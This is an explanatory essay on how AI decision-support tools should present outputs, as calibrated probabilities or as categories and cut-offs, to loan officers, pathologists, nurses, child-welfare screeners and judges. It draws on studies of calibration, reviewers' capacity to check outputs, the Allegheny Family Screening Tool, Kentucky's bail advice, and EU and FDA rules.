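The model is calibrated, since 40 of the first 100 applicants repay on time and 60 of the second 100. But among the applicants the officer likes, those with the lower estimate are more likely to repay. This could happen if the officer likes a low-scoring applicant only for a very good reason, such as a signed contract for a better job. A lender that requires a 70% chance of repayment should then approve the applicants the officer likes whom the model puts at 40% and decline those it puts at 60%, but an officer who trusts higher estimates more, as anyone would, will never do this.

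Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2025), in *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making*, call the model's confidence aligned with the expert's when this kind of reversal doesn't occur. They measure misalignment by the largest reversal, which is 15 percentage points among the applicants the officer likes. They had shown in earlier theoretical work that misalignment limits how well someone can do by always trusting higher numbers more. Their remedy is to calibrate the model separately for each level of the expert's own confidence. For the favourable cases in the table, the screen would then show 80% instead of 40%, and 65% instead of 60%.

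To test whether alignment matters in practice, researchers had 703 people play a card game that required only a basic understanding of probability. In each round, the player saw 21 cards from a pile of 65 and guessed whether a card drawn from the pile was red or black. The player then saw an AI's probability that the card was red and could change the guess. The AI's probabilities were calibrated by design, and the researchers controlled the alignment by choosing which cards to show.

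When a player's first guess was not the best one, the final guess was right at least 15 percentage points more often in the well-aligned groups than in the badly aligned one. But the groups had also seen different selections of cards, so alignment may not be the only reason for the difference. A fairer test kept the badly aligned group's cards and recalibrated only the AI's numbers. Recalibration improved players' choices by about 2 points, but the evidence of improvement was weak for games in which their first guess had been wrong.

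The remedy would be awkward for a loan officer or doctor, who would have to state their own confidence before seeing the output. The lender or hospital would need records of many such statements for the calibration. The new number would also include the expert's view, so an officer who sees 80% and then adjusts it for the signed contract would be counting the contract twice.

### Sharper numbers as persuasion

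An expert who can't check a number may judge it by how precise it looks. Schultze and Loschelder (2020), in *How numeric advice precision affects advice taking*, gave 195 people numerical advice of varying precision. People tended to follow more precise advice more closely, though the relationship was not strong. They also followed advice more closely when they thought it was higher quality, which suggests they took the extra digits as a sign of quality.

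Experts may instead become suspicious of extra digits. In *The too-much precision effect*, Loschelder, Friese and colleagues (2016) studied price negotiations with 1,320 experts and amateurs. In one experiment, 223 estate agents and 230 people in other jobs considered a house listed at €980,000 or at a similar price with more significant digits, up to figures such as €978,781.63. The most that amateurs would pay rose by about €30,000 with each extra digit. The most that agents would pay rose until the price had about five significant digits, then fell.

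A similar experiment with car salespeople tested why. They would pay up to about €22,400 when the seller asked for €28,000, €23,900 when the price was moderately precise (such as €27,830), and €20,900 when it was exact to the cent. But if the seller explained how they had adjusted an expert's valuation to reach the exact price, the salespeople would pay up to about €23,400. They apparently saw an unexplained exact price as a sign that the seller didn't know how to negotiate. Mechanics, who knew as much about cars but rarely negotiated, didn't react this way.

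Sellers want a high price, and everyone in the trade knows what a normal asking price looks like. A loan officer has no similar reason to find a predicted 63% odd, although 63.27% might well look odd. The negotiation experiments therefore add to the case for dropping or explaining unusual decimals, but not for using bands.

It is also unclear whether designers should make the numbers more persuasive. The radiologists gave the model too little weight, so a more persuasive display might have improved some of their decisions, but it could also have made them overreact more to evidence they had already taken into account. The dermatologists who trusted the altered probabilities would have done better if the numbers had been less convincing.

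## Whether a person can check each output

The clinicians often accepted the altered skin diagnoses, which were wrong, even though they could see the same photographs the model had used. An expert's chance of catching a mistake depends partly on what the software shows, because some outputs are much easier to compare with other evidence. It also depends on how many outputs the expert must review in a day.

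### What one case can reveal

An expert can check an output against the scan or the application before making a decision, and sometimes against the outcome afterward. The table gives fictional examples of both checks.

| Output | Before the decision | Once the facts of that case are known |
|---|---|---|
| "14 mm" | Measure the tumour again | The size of the error in millimetres |
| "Decay" | Look at the tooth | Right or wrong |
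| "Eczema or psoriasis" | Examine the skin | Right or wrong, but a list with an 80% target should miss one time in five |
| "70%" | Check the facts behind it | Very little |
| "Medium risk" | Check the facts behind it | Very little |
| "Approve" | Check the facts and the lender's costs | Very little, because a sensible loan can still go bad |

So categories are not always easy to check. A dentist can see that "decay" is wrong, but a lender can't tell from one default whether "medium risk" was wrong, any more than they could with a prediction of 63%. A single case casts serious doubt only on a very extreme probability. If the model gives an applicant a 99.9% chance of repaying and the applicant defaults, the lender should suspect the model or the input data.

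For less extreme probabilities, it takes a large group. Suppose a model gives some applicants a 70% chance of repaying, and only 60% of such applicants really do repay. The lender wants an 80% chance of noticing this, and accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm if the model is right. If p₀ is the stated probability and p₁ the true rate, the lender needs to follow roughly

n = (1.96√(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84√(p₁(1 − p₁)))² / (p₀ − p₁)²

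applicants, which is 172 here. If the model said 60% and the truth were 70%, it would be 181. Detecting a gap of 5 points instead of 10, with a true rate of 65%, takes about 675.

A loan officer who sees 15 applicants a month with predictions of about 70% would need almost a year to reach 172, and would then have to wait to see whether the loans were repaid. An individual officer therefore can't check the probabilities by paying closer attention, so that job falls to the lender, which has everybody's records.

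Bands speed this up, because far more applicants fall into "medium" than receive exactly 63%. But the average for a band can be right when the values inside it are wrong. If applicants given 45% and applicants given 65% all have a 55% chance of repaying, a band with equal numbers of each will look perfectly calibrated. The lender can also group stored exact values for testing, whatever the officer sees, so faster checking is no reason to show the officer bands.

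### Percentages that a pathologist can count again

Some of the percentages that models output are measurements, which a person can check. In lung cancer, for example, doctors decide who should get immunotherapy partly by the share of tumour cells that carry the protein PD-L1 on their surface, usually with cut-offs of 1% and 50%. A pathologist who doubts a figure of 40% can look at the slide and estimate the share again. There is no similar way to check a predicted 40% chance that a borrower will repay a loan.

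*Clinical relevance of AI-based PD-L1 scoring in non-small cell lung cancer* (Maniewski, Borowczak and colleagues, 2026) compared scores given independently by an algorithm and an experienced pathologist to 333 tumours. Their percentages differed by only 1.2 points on average, but they placed 20 tumours (6%) in different treatment categories. For 16 of those 20, the two scores were on different sides of the 1% cut-off, where a gap of a few tenths of a point can be enough to change the category. Because the study used only one pathologist, it can't establish which score was right for the 20 tumours.

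A screen that showed only "negative" would make a tumour at 0.9% look the same as one at 0.1%. Maniewski and colleagues recommend using the algorithm as a second opinion on borderline tumours, such as those at 0.4% to 0.9% or 40% to 49%. A pathologist who saw only the algorithm's categories could not tell which of its results were in those ranges.

However, a second look is least reliable at the lower cut-off. *Comparative performance of PD‐L1 scoring by pathologists and AI algorithms* (2025) measured agreement among six pathologists with kappa, a statistic that is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. Kappa was 0.87 for tumours at 50% or more and 0.56 for tumours below 1%. Two algorithms agreed less well with the pathologists' median score than the pathologists did with each other (0.16 and 0.55 overall, compared with 0.66). So a pathologist who rejects an algorithm's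 score of 0.8% may be right, but another pathologist could easily disagree with both.

Agreement can also rise without anybody checking the outputs. Solass, Desteffani and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Scoring Improves Interobserver Agreement in Breast Cancer Biomarker Evaluation*, asked two pathologists and three medical students to score 50 breast cancers, first by eye and four weeks later with software. For Ki67, a marker that appears in dividing cells, the cut-off was 15%. By eye, the pathologists put 79% of the tumours on the same side of the cut-off. With the software, they agreed on all of them. The students' agreement rose from 50% to 94%.

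The software gave a percentage and marked the cells it had counted, so the pathologists could check its count. Their Ki67 percentages became almost identical when they used the software. This doesn't show that they checked, because they would also agree if they had all copied its number, and fresh estimates would probably have varied more. Solass and colleagues compared the results with the original clinical reports and found the most disagreement for Ki67 near the 15% cut-off, but they had no independent assessment of which was correct. Some of the researchers work for Indica Labs, which makes the software.

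### A liver grade and its one-point tolerance

Regulators have had to decide how much checking is enough for AIM-NASH, a program that grades liver biopsies in trials of drugs for MASH. MASH, formerly called NASH, is a severe form of fatty liver disease. The program grades fat and inflammation from 0 to 3, swollen or "ballooned" cells from 0 to 2, and scarring from 0 to 4. Drug companies use these grades to decide which patients can enter a trial and whether the drug worked. In many trials, two pathologists grade each biopsy and a third settles their disagreements.

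In February 2025, the European Medicines Agency agreed that trials may replace the panel with a single pathologist who uses AIM-NASH and accepts or rejects each grade (*Qualification opinion for Artificial Intelligence-Based Measurement of Non-alcoholic Steatohepatitis Histology*, 2025). The FDA (2025) qualified the same tool on 8 December and says that pathologists remain "fully responsible for final interpretation" after reviewing the whole slide and the software's output. Neither regulator qualified the program to grade biopsies alone, and both decisions cover clinical trials, not routine care.

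The European procedure limits what the pathologist can reject. If the pathologist's grade is within one point of the software's, the pathologist records agreement and the software's grade stands. If the grades differ by two points, the slide goes to a second pathologist. In the main validation study, which included 1,501 biopsies, reviewers differed from the software by one point in 15% to 22% of cases, depending on the feature, and by two points in only 0.27% to 1.83%. The procedure therefore left the software's grade in place in the great majority of disagreements.

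The table shows how closely each grading method matched the grades of a panel of expert pathologists. The figures are weighted kappas, which count large disagreements more heavily than small ones.

| Feature | Pathologist alone | AIM-NASH alone | AIM-NASH with review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fat | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| Inflammation | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| Ballooned cells | 0.41 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| Scarring | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.65 |

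The program was clearly better than individual pathologists at grading inflammation and ballooned cells, and about equal on the other two features. Review by a pathologist barely improved this kind of accuracy. Perhaps the reviewers had few errors to correct, or they noticed one-point errors that the procedure didn't let them correct. Checking the panel's grade for each one-point disagreement would help settle this.

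EMA says the tolerance is meant to reduce individual bias and inconsistency. This is a good reason, because in an earlier part of the validation, pairs of pathologists gave the same scarring grade only 62% of the time and the same inflammation grade only 45% of the time. If every reviewer could move every grade by a point, much of that inconsistency would return. The pathologist still does useful work, such as rejecting a blurred scan or noticing a second disease.

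But one point can decide a patient's result. In a large trial of the drug resmetirom, one of the two main measures of success was an improvement in scarring of at least one stage, with no overall worsening in the other grades. Random one-point errors by the program will make the difference between drug and placebo harder to detect. If the program tends to read stage 1 as stage 2, the reviewer will have to accept the error every time. EMA noted that pathologists using AIM-NASH were worse than unaided ones at identifying stage 1 and at ruling out stage 3, and considered it debatable whether this was due to chance. It was somewhat reassured by five completed trials that researchers had regraded with the program alone, because the results moved in both directions.

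Stages are easier for pathologists to check than continuous scores, because pathologists learn to grade in stages. *AI-based automation of enrollment criteria and endpoint assessment in clinical trials* (2024) reports that the program can also produce continuous scores, which predicted how long patients with advanced scarring went without their disease progressing. If such a score put a biopsy at 2.6, a pathologist could judge whether the slide looks like stage 2 or stage 3, but would have no practice at telling 2.6 from 2.8. The score could still be useful beside the stage, because it would identify biopsies close to a boundary.

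The program also colours the areas where it found each feature. In the validation of these overlays, one pathologist counted a group of cells as ballooned, but two colleagues and the software did not. With the overlay, a person can see that they disagreed about those particular cells, which a grade of 1 or 2 would not show. Pathologists found the overlays useful or very useful 35% to 44% of the time, and were neutral in most other cases.

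### Forty-eight seconds for each output

A pathologist in a drug trial may have time to study a slide, but many reviewers have less time. Suppose a reviewer has to approve 600 outputs in an eight-hour day, which allows 48 seconds for each without a break. If a real check means rereading a file for five minutes, the reviewer can check only 96 and has to approve at least 504 without a real check. The employer can still claim that a person reviewed all 600, whatever the law requires of that person.

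Now suppose the software flags 90 outputs for review. The reviewer can check each of them properly in a total of seven and a half hours. Nobody checks the other 510, so if 1% of those are wrong, about five errors go undetected every day.

Whether checking only the flagged outputs is better than a quick look at everything depends on how well the flags pick out errors. Suppose the day's outputs contain about 23 errors, 18 of them among the 90 flagged outputs, and a five-minute check catches 90% of the errors in the outputs checked. A reviewer who spends five minutes on each flagged output then catches about 16. Someone who spent 48 seconds on every output would have to catch 70% of all the errors to do as well. That is plausible if the errors are obvious, such as a box around the wrong tooth, but not if finding one requires reading a credit report.

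If the flags were no better than chance, the 90 flagged outputs would contain only three or four of the 23 errors. A quick check of every output would then be better even if it caught just one error in seven. Before relying on flags, an employer therefore needs to know how many errors the unflagged outputs contain.

The reviewer can find out by using the half-hour left over each day to check six unflagged outputs at random. The chance that at least one of the six is wrong is about 6%, so on most days the reviewer will find no errors. But over 250 working days the reviewer will check 1,500 outputs and should find about 15 errors, which is enough to estimate the error rate roughly and to notice if it has doubled.

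The time each check takes also depends on what the software shows, and extra detail can save time when it shows the expert where the evidence is. A radiologist who sees "14 mm" with a line across the tumour can check that the line runs from edge to edge, while one who sees only "small" has to find the tumour and measure it. If a better display cut each check from five minutes to one, the reviewer could check 480 of the 600 outputs.

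### Which alarms to check

Most flags for rare problems are wrong, even when the detector is good. Suppose 1% of the patients in a hospital are deteriorating, and an alarm goes off for 90% of them and 10% of the other patients. Among 1,000 patients, it will go off for nine of the ten who are deteriorating and 99 of the 990 who are not. Only nine of the 108 alarms, or one in twelve, are right. Nurses who answer every alarm will make eleven unnecessary trips for each useful one, but if they stop answering, they will miss nearly everyone who needs help.

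A graded alarm has more than one level. Suppose the same detector gives a strong alarm when its score is very high and a weak one when the score is only fairly high. The figures below are invented but add up to the same 108 alarms.

| Signal | Deteriorating | Not deteriorating | Share of signals that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong alarm | 6 | 10 | 38% |
| Weak alarm | 3 | 89 | 3% |
| No alarm | 1 | 891 | Not applicable |

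If the nurses have time for 20 checks and all alarms sound alike, they will find one or two of the deteriorating patients. With the graded alarm, they can check all 16 strong alarms and four weak ones, and will find about six. They find more because the graded alarm shows them which alarms are strong, even though the detector is no more accurate than before.

Experiments suggest that people can use such levels. In *Likelihood alarm displays*, Sorkin and colleagues (1988) had participants do a tracking task while monitoring a set of numbers for a signal. A computer indicated how likely a signal was, using colours or synthetic speech. The graded alarms could help participants divide their attention between the two tasks, and did not necessarily add to their mental load.

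Wiczorek and Manzey (2014) tested checking more directly in *Supporting attention allocation in multitask environments*. Their participants also did two tasks at once, with either a yes-or-no alarm or a graded one, and some could look up the raw data behind an alarm before responding. People with the graded alarm did better on both tasks. Being able to look up the data improved responses to both kinds of alarm, but it worsened performance on the other task only for people with the yes-or-no alarm, presumably because those with the graded alarm could reserve their checks for doubtful cases.

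Both experiments used simulated tasks in a laboratory. They compared a few levels with a yes or no, so they don't establish whether an exact probability would have worked even better. Graded alarms also carry a risk, because a nurse who learns that only one weak alarm in 31 is real may start to ignore them all, including those for three of the ten deteriorating patients. The fact-checkers similarly put in less effort when the model's prediction seemed certain.

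### When more detail makes errors harder to catch

Once an expert opens a case, showing as much as possible may make the model's errors less likely to be corrected. In an early experiment, reported in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2021) asked people to estimate apartment prices with a model's help. People who could see how the model worked corrected its large errors less often than people who saw only its prediction. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, attribute this to people concentrating on the model's reasoning instead of the case.

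The extra detail made people's corrections worse, perhaps because it overloaded them with information or because it drew their attention to the wrong place. A designer would need to know which, because more time would help with overload but might not help someone who is studying the model's formula when they should be looking at the apartment.

Mishra and colleagues ran their own experiment with 240 people who had bought or evaluated used cars but were not dealers. Each person judged whether the asking prices of 16 cars were reasonable. GPT-5.1 gave a verdict on each car from its photographs and specifications together, and was right 75% of the time. Half the participants saw only this verdict. The others also saw the model's verdicts based on the photographs alone and on the specifications alone.

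| What participants did | Combined verdict only | With the separate verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted correct advice | 69.8% | 74.7% |
| Rejected wrong advice | 41.9% | 35.8% |
| Accepted correct advice when the separate verdicts agreed | 70.8% | 80.0% |
| Rejected wrong advice when they agreed | 37.5% | 25.0% |
| Accepted correct advice when they disagreed | 68.8% | 69.4% |
| Rejected wrong advice when they disagreed | 46.2% | 46.7% |

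Splitting the advice into parts made people more willing to accept it, whether it was right or wrong. The whole effect came from cars on which the two parts agreed, and seeing the parts disagree changed almost nothing. The researchers had chosen the cars so that the combined verdict was right 75% of the time whether or not the parts agreed, so agreement was no reason to trust the advice more.

People probably treated two answers from the same model as independent confirmation, much as the radiologists counted shared evidence twice. But the separate verdicts can't validate the combined one, because all three came from one model and could share its mistakes. Overload explains these results less well. Conflicting verdicts take more thought than matching ones, so an overloaded person should have had the most trouble with them.

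Accepting more of the advice did no harm overall, because the model was better at the task than the participants were. Those who saw the separate verdicts made about 2 percentage points more correct decisions, although this could be chance. Even the most accurate group, which saw the separate verdicts with written explanations, was right only 67% of the time, and would have reached 75% by always following the advice. The same display would probably have led people who were better than the model to make worse decisions. The participants also never learned whether they had been right, so they could not discover how little the agreement meant.

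Other kinds of detail have helped people find errors. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) gave people advice from a simulated AI and asked them whether fat made up more than a certain share of the nutrients on a plate of food. The AI sometimes showed similar plates with known fat content and sometimes listed the main ingredients it had recognised. People noticed the AI's errors more often with the similar plates, but they preferred and trusted the ingredient lists more, so choosing the display by preference would have made errors harder to notice.

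A similar plate may have worked because it is evidence from outside the output. *Beyond Confidence Scores* (Gurney, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared five ways of describing an AI's performance in a study with 272 participants. Stating the AI's overall accuracy did not improve decisions, but showing its record on similar past cases did, particularly when the AI was confident and wrong. A loan officer, then, would see the 63% and also that the model had been badly off for the last few self-employed applicants. Past cases don't always help, though. For example, similar photographs did not make the clinicians diagnosing skin conditions more accurate.

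### What a category saves and what it hides

A category saves the most time when it lets an expert skip a case. A reviewer with 600 outputs gains nothing from knowing that one skipped case is at 3% and another at 4%, provided that somebody checks a sample of the skipped cases. The saving is much smaller if the expert has to examine every case, because "medium" is only slightly quicker to read than "63%" and most of a five-minute check is spent reading the file.

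A broad category can hide an error when the wrong value and the right one share a label. Suppose a nurse enters an infant's weight as 70 kg instead of 7.0, and the software calculates a dose of 700 mg. Any children's nurse who sees that number should stop. If the screen shows only "standard dose for weight", nothing looks wrong, because the label is correct for the weight the nurse typed. An alarm for doses that are unusual at the patient's age could catch this mistake, but only if the software's designer had thought to include one.

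Labels also make a steady bias harder to recognise. If the dental software gave gum recession in millimetres, a dentist with a probe could notice that it reads about 0.75 mm too high. If it showed only "mild", "moderate" or "severe", with bands 2 mm wide and patients spread evenly across them, the same bias would move about 38% of patients into the next band up and leave the other 62% with the correct label. The dentist could easily attribute the errors to borderline cases.

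For work with many cases and few errors, the most promising approach is to sort the queue by category and show the exact value, with the evidence behind it, when the expert opens a case. A pathology laboratory could put the tumours closest to the 1% and 50% cut-offs at the top of the list. In a liver trial, the pathologist could record a grade before seeing the software's. If the two grades were one point apart, the trial could still use the software's, but the company would have a record of every disagreement and could check whether they were all in the same direction.

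## Who sets the cut-offs and who answers for the decision

A pathologist in a liver trial who must accept a grade one point away from their own is applying someone else's judgement about which errors matter. Setting a cut-off involves the same kind of judgement. Suppose a hospital treats every patient labelled "high risk" and nobody else. The threshold formula implies that a missed case is four times as bad as a false alarm if the label starts at 20%, and nine times as bad if it starts at 10%.

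The table shows how the move would affect 1,000 fictional patients. A calibrated model gives 100 of them a risk above 20%, averaging 40%. Another 200 are between 10% and 20%, averaging 15%, and the other 700 average 4%. A false alarm counts as one unit of harm.

| "High risk" starts at | Missed cases | False alarms | Harm if a missed case counts as 4 | Harm if a missed case counts as 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
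| 20% | 58 | 60 | 292 | 582 |
| 10% | 28 | 230 | 342 | 482 |

Lowering the cut-off finds 30 more cases and adds 170 false alarms. Whether that is worth it depends on how bad a missed case is compared with a false alarm, which can't be determined from the patients' records. If a doctor sees only "not high risk", the designer has already weighed the two errors by choosing the cut-off. Showing the predicted risk of 15% lets the doctor weigh them for each patient.

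The designer may never have thought about the errors a cut-off causes. A hospital might start the label at 20% because it has 100 beds, or because 20% is a round number. The cut-off affects patients the same way whatever the reason for it, so somebody should work out what it implies and ask those responsible for the patients whether they agree with it.

### Scores and labels in Allegheny County

Since August 2016, call screeners in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, have used a risk score called the Allegheny Family Screening Tool (AFST) to help decide which reports of child neglect to investigate. State law requires the county to investigate reports of abuse whatever the score. The model uses county records to estimate the probability that a court will remove a child from home within two years. The county's Department of Human Services, which runs the tool, says its staff make more than 80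 screening decisions a day (Allegheny County DHS, 2024).

Screeners never see the probability. *The Devil is in the Details*, an audit of the tool by the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), explains that the developers sorted their predictions for past children into twenty equal groups, numbered 1 to 20. A child who scores 20 is in the top 5% by predicted risk, but courts remove fewer than half of these children. Because the score is a rank, nobody can tell from a cut-off at 18 how bad the county considers a missed case without also knowing how often courts remove children who score 18.

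For some families, a label replaces the score. These were the county's rules in April 2024:

| Family | What the screener sees | Default |
|---|---|---|
| Highest score 18 to 20, at least one child under 16 | "High-risk protocol", no number | Investigate |
| Highest score 1 to 12, all children 7 or older | "Low-risk protocol", no number | Do not investigate |
| All others | The highest score among the children | None |

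Supervisors can override both defaults. Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2024), in *Algorithms, Humans and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, explain that a screener needs a supervisor's explicit approval to close a high-risk case but not to investigate a low-risk one. They also give narrower conditions for the low-risk label than the April 2024 rules do, requiring a score below 11 and no child under 12. For a family with a score of 12 and an eight-year-old, the screener would see a number and no default under those conditions, but a label and a default against investigation under the April 2024 rules. The county can make a change like this without altering the model.

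Screeners and supervisors often disagreed with the high-risk default, accepting 61% of the default investigations between December 2016 and November 2018, according to Allegheny County DHS's *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019). In the tool's first year, a technical fault made it show some wrong scores. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) studied these cases, and the county's review reports that decisions matched the correct scores more closely than the scores on the screen. The screeners had presumably noticed from the call or the family's records that something was wrong. But some screeners told other researchers that they felt pressure to follow the tool, or were reluctant to do the extra work of disagreeing with it.

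Caseworkers elsewhere seem to have grouped scores into their own bands. Wildeman and colleagues (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, analysed transcripts of caseworkers' discussions in Douglas County, Colorado. The caseworkers paid attention to very high and very low scores and disregarded those in the middle. When a score conflicted with their own view, they rarely changed their decision, usually because they thought the algorithm gave too much weight to a family's history and had too little information about its present situation. If screeners in Allegheny are similar, they see exact numbers mainly for the middle scores, which they are least likely to use, while the label doesn't show them whether a family scored 18 or 20.

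### What critics and the county say

The ACLU's audit argues that choices such as the twenty groups and the labels are policies, and that the county and its developers made them without meaningful democratic oversight. One such choice is to use the highest score in the household. In the audit's hypothetical family, children aged 5, 10 and 15 score 5, 10 and 18. The report concerns the youngest, but the screener sees "high-risk protocol" because of the eldest's score.

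Under this rule, more families get the label. About 15% of children score 18 or more, because the developers defined the scores that way. If three siblings' scores were unrelated, the chance that at least one reached 18 would be 1 − 0.85³, or 39%. Siblings' scores are probably similar, so the true figure should be lower, but still above 15%. When the ACLU applied the rules to reports from 2010 to 2014, 33% of Black households and 20% of others got the high-risk label, a gap that household size did not explain.

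The audit also found people whose data differed only in whether the alleged perpetrator had a record of using behavioural health services. Scores were up to 3 points higher when there was such a record, enough to move a family from 15, which has no default, to 18. HRDAG (2023), a human rights data group that worked on the audit, reports that the ACLU and the Justice Department were concerned that the tool would permanently flag parents with disabilities.

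The county replies that screening was worse before it had the tool, when screeners investigated almost half of the lowest-risk cases and closed one in four of the highest-risk ones. Its director of human services, Erin Dalton, told the Associated Press, in a report republished by the Pulitzer Center, that nobody should have to make about 15,000 of these decisions a year with such imperfect information.

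The best evidence for the county comes from the 2026 version of the study by Rittenhouse and colleagues. Before the tool, screeners were 11 percentage points more likely to investigate a report about a Black child than one about a white child. The tool reduced this gap by about 3 points, mostly among high-risk families, for whom investigation is usually the default. Differences between individual screeners also shrank. Two of the three researchers helped build the tool. The team compared reports from before and after its introduction instead of assigning it at random, so other changes in the county could have contributed to these results.

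*Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (2022) found that the tool alone would have produced larger racial disparities than screeners did with its help. This can be true alongside the earlier finding, even though the two seem to conflict, because screeners with the tool may treat families more equally than either screeners without it or the tool alone. It remains unclear whether the tool alone or screeners using it are more accurate, since the researchers' two analyses gave opposite answers.

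The tool may help even without the high-risk label. *Better Together?* (2025) reports a randomised experiment in child protection in which some workers saw a purely informational score from 1 to 20, and fewer children were hospitalised with injuries. This suggests a score can help without a default, though the experiment didn't compare scores with and without one.

Labels can also obscure what the model predicts. Allegheny County's model predicts removal by a court, which can happen for reasons other than harm. But the county DHS's current web page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, describes the score as the likelihood that a child will experience harm. A screener who sees only "high risk" could easily assume it means a high risk of harm. The county has considered showing separate scores for several outcomes, which would reduce this confusion.

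### How judges responded to levels and advice

Courts have faced similar choices with pretrial tools such as the PSA. Local officials, including prosecutors and public defenders, help choose the table that turns PSA scores into advice for judges. *If it didn't happen, why would I change my decision?* (2022) describes a table coloured from green for the least restrictive conditions to red for the most restrictive. According to *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024), the formula behind the advice can include a jurisdiction's resources and its tolerance for risk. Defendants with the same scores could therefore get different advice in neighbouring counties.

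Kentucky judges already had risk levels when the state introduced its advice, so it is easier to tell what the advice added. The state's own tool gave each defendant up to 24 points. The Minneapolis Fed's *Who decides?* lists the levels as low (0 to 5), moderate (6 to 13) and high (14 to 24). Court officers phoned judges with the level but not the points. In June 2011, a new law recommended that judges release low-risk and moderate-risk defendants without requiring money bail. The points and levels stayed the same.

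Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, shows how much depended on setting the cut-off at 14 points. About 90% of cases were low or moderate risk, but judges had been setting bail without money in only 32% of all cases. To match existing practice, the law would have had to recommend leniency only below 4 points. The same predictions could have supported either cut-off, but the legislature chose 14 because it wanted fewer people in jail.

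After the law took effect, the share of low-risk and moderate-risk defendants who got bail without money rose by about 15 percentage points, from 31%. There was no similar rise for high-risk defendants. Part of the increase may have come from judges who had not considered the risk level before, because the law also required them to consider it. After allowing for this, Albright estimates that the advice alone increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40% for defendants near the cut-off.

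If the advice had only told judges about risk, it should have had no effect on those who already knew the risk level. Albright suggests that it reduced the consequences of a mistake for the judge. If somebody the judge releases is arrested again, the judge can point out that the legislature recommended release. The results fit this explanation, but they don't rule out others. Some judges may have deferred to the legislature, or found it easier to accept the advice than to give a reason for rejecting it, even though the reason could be just a couple of words.

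The advice affected releases less than bail terms, probably in part because some defendants would have paid bail and gone home anyway. The American Constitution Society (2018) reports that the release rate for low-risk and moderate-risk defendants rose from 63% to 67%. It would have risen by 37 percentage points if judges had always followed the advice.

Judges in Dane County, Wisconsin, could also accept, modify or ignore the PSA's advice. In the trial reported in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), court staff gave the judge the PSA's scores and advice only when the case number ended in an even digit. Decisions sometimes departed from the advice whether or not the judge had seen it. Neither this trial nor the Kentucky study compared a level with an exact probability, so they show more about the effect of advice than about how much detail judges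 need.

### The law in December 2026

Under Article 13 of the EU's AI Act, developers of high-risk systems must make them transparent enough for users to interpret the output and use it appropriately. Under Article 14, they must design the systems so that a human overseer can interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stay alert to the danger of relying on it too much. High-risk uses include credit assessment and many kinds of law enforcement.

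These duties don't apply yet. Pinsent Masons' *Rules on 'high-risk' AI to be delayed under EU 'omnibus' deal* lists transparency and human oversight among the high-risk rules the EU planned to postpone. The amendment postponing them took effect on 27 July 2026, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as credit scoring, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into other regulated products.

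The Act favours neither precise values nor categories. Users would struggle to interpret "medium" without knowing the cut-offs, or "63%" from a model that nobody had checked for calibration. But Article 14 does seem to count against showing only a recommendation, because an officer who sees just "decline" has little basis for reversing it.

EU data protection law restricts decisions that software makes without human involvement and that significantly affect someone. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, scores people on how likely they are to repay, and banks use the score to decide whether to lend. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the EU's Court of Justice ruled that calculating this score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Verfassungsblog (2023) explains that the Court relied on the German court's account, in which banks almost always refused applicants with poor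 scores.

This ruling doesn't favour either format. The Court was considering a probability, but a label that banks followed just as closely would presumably count as a decision too. The ruling poses a problem for calibrated coarsening, though, because the more often loan officers follow the model, the easier it is to argue that the software made the decision. A lender that keeps officers for legal protection could then lose some of that protection.

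In the United States, software that supports doctors' decisions is exempt from regulation as a medical device if it meets criteria set by Congress. The FDA reads one of these, Criterion 3, as denying the exemption to software that gives a single specific output instead of several options. In its 2022 guidance, the FDA counted any probability or score for a specific disease as such an output. FDA Law Blog's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* reports that the 2026 guidance deletes that statement.

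The FDA also now chooses not to regulate software that makes a single recommendation, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. But it still believes such software fails Criterion 3, so it could reverse this policy without a change in the law. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) points out that the FDA has not defined "clinically appropriate".

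Some risk scores remain regulated. McDermott's *FDA loosens the reins* notes that one of the FDA's examples of software it will not regulate produces a risk score, but only from data with established relevance. Arnall Golden Gregory's *(Don't Fear) the Regulator* adds that software can go unregulated if it estimates future cardiovascular risk from facts such as blood pressure and smoking history, but not if it predicts an imminent event.

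The 2022 guidance therefore gave developers a reason to show a list of options instead of a risk or a single recommendation, but the 2026 guidance removes much of that reason. Neither version gives developers an obvious reason to prefer "14%" to "high risk", or the reverse.

### Uniform rules and personal responsibility

Since the law leaves the format open, organisations have to decide how much of the judgement to leave to their experts. A published cut-off gives everyone with the same score the same label, whoever answers the phone. Outsiders can also examine it, which they can't do with the private thresholds of individual screeners. The ACLU could calculate how many Black households would get the high-risk label because the county had written down its rule.

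A cut-off can also have more democratic authority than an expert's own threshold. Kentucky's legislature decided how lenient bail should be, and voters could hold its members responsible. But a software company that sets a cut-off at 20% because it looks reasonable has no such authority. A badly placed cut-off also causes the same mistake for everyone it affects.

Categories are harder to audit if an organisation doesn't keep the scores behind them. Kentucky's court data contained the levels but not the points, so Albright had to recalculate the points from each defendant's record to compare defendants at 13 points with those at 14.

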